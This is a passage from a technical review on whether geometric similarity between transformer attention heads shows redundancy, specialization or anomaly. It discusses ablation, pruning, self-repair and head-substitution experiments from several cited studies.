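*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tracks the 128 heads and 16 MLPs of Pythia-1B, a public language model, across 154 training checkpoints. For each component, it calculates the Fisher trace, which measures how steeply the loss rises on average when the component's weights change. The median rank correlation between two components' Fisher trace curves was 0.91, but it was only 0.47 for the effects of removing the components.

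Ji and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.51 between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its own removal effect. The correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect of all components. Most of the relationship therefore reflects a trend across the whole model, and clustering such curves could easily miss what distinguishes one head from another.

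The Fisher trace and the learning coefficient are different measures, so this doesn't overturn the earlier clusters. Wang and colleagues also say they couldn't have clustered the heads confidently from their final coefficients alone, which suggests the shape of the curves mattered. Scaling every curve to the same height before clustering would test whether it did.

Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling method moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates no longer described the area around the trained model. They then restricted the samples to a region where predictions stayed almost the same. With this restriction, their estimate of the learning coefficient ranked components much as removing them did on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets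 in natural text.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) groups tokens instead of heads. It maps 780,000 vectors from Pythia-14M, each describing the model's response to one token in context. The clusters include sentence openings, mathematical text and code, and show which patterns the model distinguishes.

### Testing geometry against known types of head

Yamagiwa and colleagues could compare their clusters for GPT-2 small with an independent answer, which most clustering studies lack, because earlier research had identified the heads involved in a task called indirect object identification. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to predict "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

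Yamagiwa and colleagues started from these labels and added previous-token and induction heads that scored highly in their own tests. This gave labels to 36 of the 144 heads. They then tested whether the projection kernel, which measures overlap between subspaces, gave high scores to pairs containing these heads.

#### Precision and recall

The test ranks pairs by similarity and goes down the list. Precision is the share of heads found so far that have a label, and recall is the share of all labelled heads that have been found so far. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1.

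Suppose a ranked list has four items, and only the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 at the first correct item and 2/3 at the second, so PR-AUC, computed as the average of the two, is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking of a long list scores about the share of correct items, so PR-AUC is hard to interpret without that share. For the ranking discussed in this section, the share is 36/144 = 0.25.

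Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. They compared the output weights of the earlier head with the query, key or value weights of the later one:

| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA of weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
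| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Random ranking, approximately | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(Procrustes similarity compares two sets of weights after rotating one to fit the other as well as possible.)

The Composition Score is barely better than a random ranking on average, and worse than random for queries and values. The projection kernel does clearly better, except for values, where CKA and Procrustes similarity both beat it. The projection kernel also had the highest average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141 for the Composition Score) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

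Part of the advantage may come from depth. The heads that copy names are mostly in late layers, while the pairs that the Composition Score ranks highest include many unlabelled heads in early layers. A measure that favoured late layers might also score above 0.25. Ranking pairs by layer alone would show how much of the 0.395 requires geometry. On the other hand, the labels cover only a few functions, so the test counts a head with a real but unknown function as an error.

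#### Finding heads of the same type

The second test, which is closer to clustering, measures whether two heads of the same type have similar query, key, value or output weights. The average PR-AUC was 0.047 for the projection kernel, 0.038 for Procrustes similarity and 0.013 for the Composition Score.

Correct pairs are very rare in this test. Induction heads, for example, form only 15 of the 10,296 pairs, or 0.15%. For a type of that size, an average precision of 0.047 would be about 30 times better than a random ranking, but it still means only about one correct pair in every 21. Grouping heads by their highest kernels would therefore mostly combine heads of different types.

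The same results look much better under another common score, ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The projection kernel scored 0.809, but there are more than 10,000 incorrect pairs, so on average almost 2,000 of them still rank above each correct pair. Heads of the same type also tend to be in nearby layers, so ranking pairs by the distance between their layers would again be a useful baseline.

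The projection kernel therefore contains information about a head's function but is too imprecise to assign the head to a type. It works better for choosing which heads to examine.

### Deciding whether a head is anomalous

A head can be unusual on one measure and ordinary on every other, so anyone who calls a head anomalous has to name the measure. It is best to compare the head with others in its layer first. Otherwise, every head in the first layer may look anomalous because its input differs from that of heads in later layers.

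Standard deviations are unreliable for finding outliers in such small groups because one extreme head raises the standard deviation used to judge it. Among $n$ heads, no head can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 3.18 for a layer of 12 heads and 2.47 for a layer of 8, so no head in a layer of 8 can reach the usual cutoff of 3. The median and the typical distance from the median are more reliable because one extreme value hardly changes them.

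The number of heads we test also matters. A cutoff that selects 5% of ordinary heads by chance will select about seven of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

To rule out the artefacts that distort other comparisons of heads, the analyst should next repeat the measurement with every vector scaled to length 1, without the first token, and with each set of shared keys and values counted once. Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't look for hubs in Qwen2 because it uses grouped-query attention, and the copied keys and values produced many tied scores. A head that still stands out after these checks is a good candidate for closer study.

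### A hub in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues found one such head, L4H7 (head 7 in layer 4, counting both from zero). When they drew lines between the pairs of heads with the highest projection kernels, many lines met at this head. Its value weights read from directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output weights write to directions that many later heads read from.

This suggested that L4H7 might attend mostly from each token to itself, reading what earlier heads had written at that position and passing it on to later ones. Researchers call such a head an identity head because its attention pattern is close to the identity matrix, with most of the weight on the diagonal. Yamagiwa and colleagues then measured how much each head attends from tokens to themselves, and L4H7 was among the highest.

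The confirmation is convincing because it uses attention patterns on text, while the hypothesis came from weights alone. Only 10 of the 144 heads counted as identity heads, so a randomly chosen head had about a 7% chance of being one. Several other hubs were also identity heads.

It is less clear how much L4H7 contributes. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones, so the model may not need a head to relay it. A head's layer also affects the result, because a head in layer 4 has 48 earlier heads that could connect to it, while a head in layer 1 has only 12. Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't correct for this because dividing by the number of candidates inflated the scores of early heads. Comparing L4H7 with the other 11 heads in its layer would avoid the problem.

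### Heads that attend mostly to the first token

The most common anomaly is a head that uses the first token as an attention sink. In many models, this token marks the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head can put most of its weight on the marker with little effect on its output.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured this with the average attention that the first token receives:

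$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

The score depends on $T$, the number of tokens in the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.09 on 50 tokens and 0.014 on 500, so heads can be compared only on texts of equal length. Sok and colleagues found that the scores of the strongest first-token heads fell most slowly as texts grew longer.

They removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on the broad MMLU exam. Removing high-scoring heads barely changed accuracy, while removing low-scoring ones sometimes reduced it. High-scoring heads were concentrated in deeper layers, but Llama also had some in early layers, where removing one occasionally reduced accuracy. Attention to the first token therefore doesn't always mean that a head is idle.

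Removing single heads is a weak test in a model with more than 1,000 of them, since the others can often compensate. The researchers therefore also removed many at once, starting with the highest scores. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Multiple choice, full model | Multiple choice, pruned | GSM8K, full model | GSM8K, pruned |
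|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8% | 64.1% | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 86.1% | 31.7% |

The pruning ratio was 12.5%, except in the multiple-choice tests of Gemma 3 12B and Llama, where it was 25%. Two other pruning methods, one using weight size and one also using activations, gave lower multiple-choice averages and GSM8K scores in every model.

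The results show that many first-token heads are unnecessary for multiple-choice questions, but some matter for other tasks. Qwen3-4B lost about 1 point on MMLU but 54 points on GSM8K, possibly because Sok and colleagues calculated the scores on MMLU questions. A head may attend to the first token on those questions and become active only when the model has to work through a calculation. Llama's perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 7.71 to 20.55 at the higher ratio, compared with 10.75 for the activation-based method.

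Depth may again explain part of the success, because other studies have found that deeper layers are easier to prune. When Sok and colleagues removed whole layers from Llama, removing the late ones gave better average accuracy than choosing layers by first-token attention. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show how much the score contributes.

The choice of measure strongly affects which heads look unimportant. In Llama, the heads with the most first-token attention and those with the smallest weights had an overlap of 0.113, meaning that 11.3% of the heads on either list were on both. Two random lists that each contained a quarter of the heads would overlap by about 0.143, so heads that look unimportant on one measure are no more likely than usual to look unimportant on the other.

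Sok and colleagues point out that the score assumes a standard softmax. If a model adds a constant to the softmax denominator, a head's weights can all approach zero, so the head no longer has to put excess attention on the first token.

### When cosine similarity does measure specialization

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how heads specialize in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a hidden signal. The model has to find and return that vector.

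Each head $h$ has a single vector $k_h$ and scores every token $x_j$ with the dot product $k_h \cdot x_j$. It applies the softmax to these scores and averages the tokens with the resulting weights. The model then averages the outputs of its heads. The heads have no separate query and key weights, so they have no internal coordinates that could differ, and every $k_h$ lies in the same space as the input.

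The cosine of $k_a$ and $k_b$ then equals the correlation between the two heads' scores, $k_a \cdot x$ and $k_b \cdot x$, on tokens without the signal, because the random parts of the tokens vary equally in every direction. Heads with a cosine of 1 rank all tokens in the same order. The heads copy tokens without changing them, so they can differ only in where they attend.

#### How the heads separate

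In one version of the task, the signal has a constant part along a direction $u$ and a part with random sign along a perpendicular direction $v$. Sagitova and colleagues show that all the heads first learn $u$, and that some later turn towards $v$ and others towards $-v$. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the heads learned $u$ in about 1 unit of training time and began to separate at about 10 units.

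Suppose the two heads have reached $k_1 = au + bv$ and $k_2 = au - bv$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Their cosine is

$$\cos(k_1, k_2) = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The cosine is 1 when $b = 0$ and the heads are identical, 0.6 when $b$ is half of $a$, and 0 when $b = a$. After the first stage, the cosine therefore falls as the heads specialize.

If the signal has two parts and both change sign, four heads can learn the four combinations of signs. Heads that differ in both signs have a cosine of −1, and the average over all six pairs is −1/3, the lowest possible for four vectors. In this setting, a strongly negative cosine means two heads detect opposite versions of the signal.

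The type of softmax also affects what the heads learn. With standard softmax, heads learn mixtures of the underlying directions, and any head that doesn't match the current signal still adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues propose a version that normalizes the weights across all heads together, so the heads that match best can dominate. With this version, heads tend to learn one direction each. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the standard heads learned blends of several digits, while heads using the new version learned distinct digits.

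Heads in real transformers don't meet the conditions that give the cosine this meaning, because they have separate query, key and value weights and their inputs vary far more in some directions than in others.

Even in the simple model, a low cosine between heads doesn't prove that they have specialized. Before training, the heads are random vectors in 10,000 dimensions, so their cosines are within about 0.01 of zero. The cosine rises as the heads learn the constant direction, then falls as they specialize. To distinguish trained specialists from untrained heads, Sagitova and colleagues also track the dot product of each head with the signal directions. This dot product starts close to zero and grows as the head learns.

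## Testing whether similar heads do the same thing

Since similar vectors don't guarantee similar jobs, researchers test heads by experiment, but each kind of experiment leaves some explanations open.

### How geometry and function come apart

Similar vectors can have different effects. Suppose two heads write (10, 1) and (10, −1) to the residual stream. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If later layers read only the second coordinate, one head raises the probability of a word and the other lowers it.

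Different vectors can have the same effect. If one head writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 1), the cosine similarity of their outputs is 0, but a later layer that adds the two coordinates computes 1 from either output.

Two heads may also be similar only on the sampled text. Suppose one head attends from a noun to the previous token, and another to the noun's article. In "the dog", both attend to "the". In "the old dog", the first attends to "old" and the second still attends to "the". A sample without adjectives would make the two heads look like copies.

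Removing a head can have little effect because another head compensates for it. Suppose head A writes 2 units towards the correct answer, and head B, in a later layer, adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 2. B writes nothing in the intact model, so comparing the heads' outputs there would not pair it with A. Removing either head alone leaves the total at 2, but removing both reduces it to 0.

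### Held-out and designed inputs

The easiest test compares the heads on new text and on inputs designed to reveal differences between them. Random text alone is often not enough. If the heads differ on one token in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of missing the difference. The designed inputs change one thing at a time, for example by putting one, two or three adjectives between an article and its noun.

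If the heads stay as similar on these inputs as they were on the original text, that is evidence that they are redundant. They are not copies if they reliably differ on even one kind of input and the difference affects the model's predictions.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that tests on familiar data can miss a lot. They trained small two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The second-layer head learned to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

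The researchers collected this head's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and found their main directions with a singular value decomposition, which resembles PCA. They projected every query and key onto the first few directions and ran the model with these simplified vectors. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training. On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Replacing each query and key with the nearest k-means centre produced the same kind of gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures.

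Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the model needed on harder strings. Two heads could similarly share their four main directions and differ in the rest. They would then look nearly identical on a PCA plot, and might also behave alike in tests on familiar text.

A harder test set could also magnify small errors from any source. The attention patterns diverged more on the unfamiliar strings, so the gap doesn't come only from later layers being more sensitive to errors on those strings. Adding random errors of the same size to the queries and keys would show how much of the gap is specific to the discarded directions.

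Studying only a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate how well the original generalizes. When Friedman and colleagues made the head give all its attention to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the simplified model did slightly better.

The researchers repeated the test on larger models, with four layers of four heads, trained to predict the next character of Java code. They reduced the queries and keys of one head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest on repeated words, for a head that appeared to be an induction head. Simplifying that head left 75% of the original model's correct predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply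 nested Java code produced no clear gap, possibly because real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

### Removing one head

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a head, but the result varies with what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head always writes between 4 and 6 units along some direction, with a mean of 5. Replacing its output with zero shifts the residual stream by about 5 units, while replacing it with the mean shifts the stream by at most 1. If later layers rely on the constant 5, zeroing the head can seriously damage the model's performance even if the variation around 5 carries no useful information. For this reason, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose and distinguishes values the model normally produces from those outside its usual range.

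If ablating a head hurts performance, that is evidence that other heads don't already do everything it did. If performance holds up, the test shows only that the model could do without the head on that text, which can happen even when no other head has similar vectors or the same function. The text may not have required the head's function, another component may have compensated, or the correct answer may have scored far enough above the alternatives to stay first after the ablation.

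Single ablations establish little, as an early study shows. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, only eight changed the score significantly when removed one at a time, and for four of those the score improved. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads were "redundant given the rest of the model".

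Each head was dispensable only while most of the others remained. The 96 published score changes from removing single heads add up to a gain of about 2.5 points, but when the researchers removed 80% of the encoder's heads together, the score fell from 36 to about 30.

Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads across the whole translation model, and about 40% in BERT, before the score fell noticeably. They also reduced each layer in turn to its best head. For most layers of the translation model, this lowered the score only slightly, but for the last layer connecting the French output to the English input, it lowered the score by 13.6 points. The effects of removing a head were moderately consistent across two datasets, with a correlation above 0.5 for each model, so some heads mattered more than others on both kinds of text.

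### Removing both heads

Removing two heads separately and then together tests whether they cover for each other. Let $D_a$ and $D_b$ be the increases in loss from removing each head, and $D_{ab}$ the increase from removing both. Their interaction is

$$I = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b$$

These invented results show how to interpret it:

| Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Likely explanation |
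|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Either head can supply what the model needs |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | The test hardly depends on either head |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | The heads make separate contributions |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | Neither head is useful without the other |

A large positive interaction supports redundancy. An interaction near zero counts against redundancy if the heads matter to the test, but is weak evidence either way if removing both is harmless. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that standard definitions of a faithful explanation assume each component's effect is independent of the others, which is false when heads are redundant.

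The measured interaction between two heads also depends on the performance metric. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 logits (a logit is a token's score before the final softmax), and each head contributes 2. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still correct, but removing both puts it 1 logit behind. The interaction is therefore strong in accuracy, because only the double ablation causes an error, but zero in logits, because the double ablation's loss of 4 is the sum of the two single losses. Logits are the better measure, although later layers can still respond in ways that aren't additive.

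Even a real interaction doesn't prove that the heads work the same way. One head might find the answer by its position and the other by its meaning. They can replace each other while both clues are available, but a test that removes one clue will show the difference.

Removing every pair of heads in turn would take thousands of runs even in a small model, so geometric similarity is useful for choosing which pairs to test. But it can miss backup heads that are inactive in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these by removing the main heads first and measuring how much more each remaining head then matters. The paper tests this method on eight known backups for the three heads that copy the correct name in indirect object identification.

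The paper ranked the other 141 heads and calculated the probability that a known backup ranked above a non-backup. With ordinary single ablation, this probability was 0.60, little better than chance, and on average about 53 of the 133 non-backups ranked above each backup. After the main heads were removed, the probability was 0.94, and about 8 non-backups ranked above each backup. Testing heads one at a time in the intact model would therefore have missed most of these backups.

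### What makes up for a missing head

Researchers use the term "self-repair" for a model's partial recovery after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have caused the compensation.

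Layer normalization can also compensate for a removed head, by dividing the residual stream by a smaller number. Suppose the final stream is (6, 8), with length 10, and the first coordinate favours the correct answer. Dividing by the length makes that coordinate 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (2, 0.5) leaves (4, 7.5), with length 8.5. Dividing by the old length would give 0.4, but dividing by the new one gives 0.47. Normalization therefore recovers about a third of the loss without a change in any other component.

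*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this effect in Pythia-160M. It removed a head from the last layer, where the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel. No later head or MLP could compensate, so only the final normalization could explain the recovery.

In larger ablations, several effects combine to offset the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed the outputs of retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the correct answer's logit fell by 0.97 less than these heads had contributed in the intact model. Changes in other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits. The rest came from the final normalization and from a weaker effect of copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logits of copied words.

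When a head is removed, weaker opposition from another head can look like a backup taking over. Suppose head A writes 3 units towards an answer and head B writes 1.5 units against it, for a total of 1.5. Without A, B writes nothing and the total is 0. The answer loses 1.5 units instead of 3, even though no other component has replaced A. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model. On indirect object identification, all seven heads that followed its rule for the effect were counterweights like B.

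An analyst can separate these explanations by holding the normalization fixed and measuring each later component's output before and after the ablation. A component is a possible backup if it starts pushing towards the answer, and a counterweight if it only pushes against the answer less than before.

### Pruning while the model keeps training

If training continues during pruning, the remaining heads can take on new functions. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned translation models this way. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and added a penalty for every open gate. They let the encoder's weights change during this further training but kept the weights of the decoder, which generates the translation, fixed.

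Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model, and it lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film and television subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. The researchers had already identified heads that attend to neighbouring words, to grammatically related words and to the rarest words in a sentence. Pruning removed these specialized heads last, and a model with 17 heads still performed all of these functions.

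This is good evidence that the functions matter. As the number of heads fell further, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that the model can reorganize its work into fewer heads, but not that the removed heads had duplicated other heads beforehand.

When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention from 144 heads to 36, the model's score fell from 29.6 to 29.06. A model trained from scratch with the same 36 heads scored lower, at 28.56. Extra heads may therefore help during training even if the finished model can do without them.

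In the simple model that Sagitova and colleagues analysed, about $H - F$ of the $H$ heads can be removed without much loss, where $F$ is the number of hidden features in the data. This leaves one head per feature, so a model with eight heads and three features could lose about five. The researchers rescaled the remaining output after each removal so that the test did not penalize the model merely for having fewer heads. In a real language model nobody knows $F$, so the number of heads that can be removed doesn't reveal which ones share a function.

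### Putting one head in another's place

Substitution tests duplication more directly than removal because it replaces part or all of one head's computation with another's instead of deleting it. An analyst can test whether heads A and B attend alike by giving B the attention pattern of A while keeping B's values and output weights. Replacing B's whole output with A's, after the output weights, tests whether they make the same contribution.

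One way to score the result is to compare the damage from swapping with the damage from removing B:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{swap}}}{D_{\text{remove}}}$$

If removal raises the loss by 0.20 and a swap raises it by 0.02, the recovery is 90%. This recovery supports redundancy if it holds on new text and in both directions, and if a random head from the same layer does much worse. A recovery no better than the random head's refutes redundancy. The score means little if removing B is almost harmless, because nearly any replacement would pass. In that case, the analyst should first disable the known backups or find text on which B matters.

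#### Sharing attention patterns within a layer

Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2024) used this kind of sharing to speed up trained models. They used 1,024 text samples to choose the number of clusters in each layer. For each new input, the model ran normally for five tokens, and k-means then grouped the heads by their attention scores. From then on, one head in each cluster computed the attention pattern for the whole cluster, while every head kept its own values.

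The table shows accuracy for LLaMA-7B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| What the heads in a cluster shared | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 79.8% | 47.5% |
| Patterns, with new clusters for each input | 77.8% | 47.0% |
| Patterns, with fixed clusters | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Patterns and values | 61.9% | 41.3% |

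The difference between new and fixed clusters shows that heads that attend alike on one text may attend differently on another. With new clusters for each input, the larger model LLaMA-33B lost at most 0.21 points on five tests.

Sharing the values as well reduced accuracy much more. On PIQA, where guessing scores 50% because each question has two options, the model lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to remove whole heads from smaller models like LLaMA.

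But their test may have underestimated how interchangeable the heads are, because different heads' values don't share coordinates. Suppose head A's output weights leave its value unchanged, and head B's swap the two coordinates. If A's value is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), both heads write (1, 0). But passing A's value through B's output weights gives (0, 1), so the substitution fails even though the heads are functionally identical. If each head kept its own output weights, as the description suggests, some of the loss could come from this mismatch. Swapping complete head outputs would avoid the problem, as would fitting a linear map between the values, although rebuilding half the keys and values with such maps still lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 10 points.

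The patterns may also be similar partly because heads concentrate on the first token, as Agarwal and colleagues show for several heads in LLaMA-7B. Sharing a pattern among such heads may do little harm, but that doesn't show that heads which attend to particular content are interchangeable.

#### Copying patterns between layers

*Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared heads in different layers by the share of attention they gave to the same tokens. In a BERT model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the best match between neighbouring layers had a similarity of about 0.8. The least similar head in a layer scored below 0.5 even with its closest match. Heads in a smaller BERT model were less similar when it was trained on random text than when it was trained on Wikipedia. This held whichever text the researchers used for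 the comparison, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the similarity.

They then built models in which some layers copy attention patterns from the layer before, while each head keeps its own values. When 6 of BERT's 12 layers copied all their patterns, it scored 85.27% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 85.32% for the standard model. A vision transformer with the same arrangement fell from 84.51% to 83.55% on image classification, even though its layers had been more similar to each other than BERT's. Similarity therefore didn't reliably predict how much accuracy copying would lose, although the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

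These models used copied patterns from the start of training, so their other weights could adapt. The copying also went by head number rather than measured similarity. The results show that a model can learn to work with fewer distinct patterns, but not that a standard model would keep working if the same change were made after training.

#### Sharing a choice of tokens

*ProxyAttn* shares even less across heads. It averages the queries and keys of a group of heads and uses the result to rank blocks of tokens in a long prompt. Each head then takes its own number of top-ranked blocks and computes attention within them using its own queries, keys and values.

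On the longest texts in RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.3 with one proxy per layer and 77.0 with full attention. The score for Qwen2.5-7B, which needed about four proxies, fell from 78.9 to 77.1. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using one proxy for 64 heads reduced the score from 65.0 to 62.2.

The attention sink does not fully explain the overlap between heads. With the first tokens left out and the remaining attention rescaled, the heads still gave high weight to many of the same tokens. But this check counted the 1,024 tokens with the highest weights in a text of about 8,000, so heads could share the same eighth of the text and still weight the tokens within it differently.

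The averaged proxy is also not one of the model's heads. Llama 3.1 8B has eight sets of keys per layer, so multiplying the average query by the average key combines every group's queries with every group's keys. Only 8 of the 64 combinations pair queries and keys from the same group, and the scores from the other 56 depend partly on arbitrary coordinates. Jin and colleagues found that large query and key coordinates sit at similar positions in different heads, which may be why the method works.

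This could also explain why Qwen needs more proxies. Qwen has four sets of keys per layer, so with four proxies each set can have its own, and each proxy then averages only queries that share coordinates. *ProxyAttn* suggests that the cause may be the large number of queries per set of keys. Using an actual head as the proxy, instead of an average, would help show whether Qwen's heads really agree less than Llama's.

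| Method | What heads share | What each head keeps | Training with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProxyAttn* | A ranking of token blocks | Number of blocks, attention within them, values | No |
| *CHAI* | Attention patterns within a cluster | Values | No |
| Reuse Transformers | Attention patterns from the previous layer | Values | Yes |

None of these successful methods shares a complete head output, so none establishes that two heads make the same contribution.

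### Comparing the features behind the scores

Two heads may pass a substitution test because the test text never separates them. Attributing their attention scores to interpretable features can suggest where to look for a difference. If feature $f$ has direction $u_f$ and activity $a_f(i)$ at token $i$, the score is approximately

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\, u_f^\top B\, u_g$$

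where $B$ is the QK matrix. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The sum is approximate because features don't reconstruct the residual stream perfectly, and rotary embeddings require the version of $B$ for the distance between the two tokens. The analyst should also subtract each term's average over the attended tokens, since the softmax cancels it.

Suppose two heads both attend from a closing bracket to the matching opening one, with an attention score of 6. In the first head, 5 of the 6 points come from features for closing and opening brackets, while in the second, 5 come from features for the end and start of any enclosed passage. The heads look alike on text with brackets, but based on these features, only the second should also match quotation marks.

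Two heads are more likely to be redundant if the same pairs of features drive both on varied text and both write similar features to the residual stream. They are less likely to be redundant if different pairs drive them, unless those features always occur together. Either result still needs an intervention, such as replacing the brackets with quotation marks and measuring both heads again, because features can fail to show a limit on a head's behaviour, as they did for the head whose response to years stopped at 1986.

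The table matches each common claim about a head with the evidence it needs.

| Claim | Geometric sign | False alarms to rule out | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | High cosine between head outputs, or accurate prediction from another head | Shared keys and values, a common mean, the first token, a narrow residual stream | Swap the outputs in both directions on new and designed text where removal does harm, and compare with a random head from the same layer |
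| Specialized | Low similarity to other heads, or a separate cluster | Near-orthogonality of large random vectors, differences in depth, arbitrary internal coordinates | Predict the head's behaviour on new inputs from a written rule, then check that ablation harms that behaviour more than others, with backups disabled |
| Anomalous | A large distance from the layer's median on a named measure | Vector length, the first token, a few unusual texts, the number of heads tested | Repeat the measurement with these effects removed, then compare ablations on several tasks with those of ordinary heads in the same layer |
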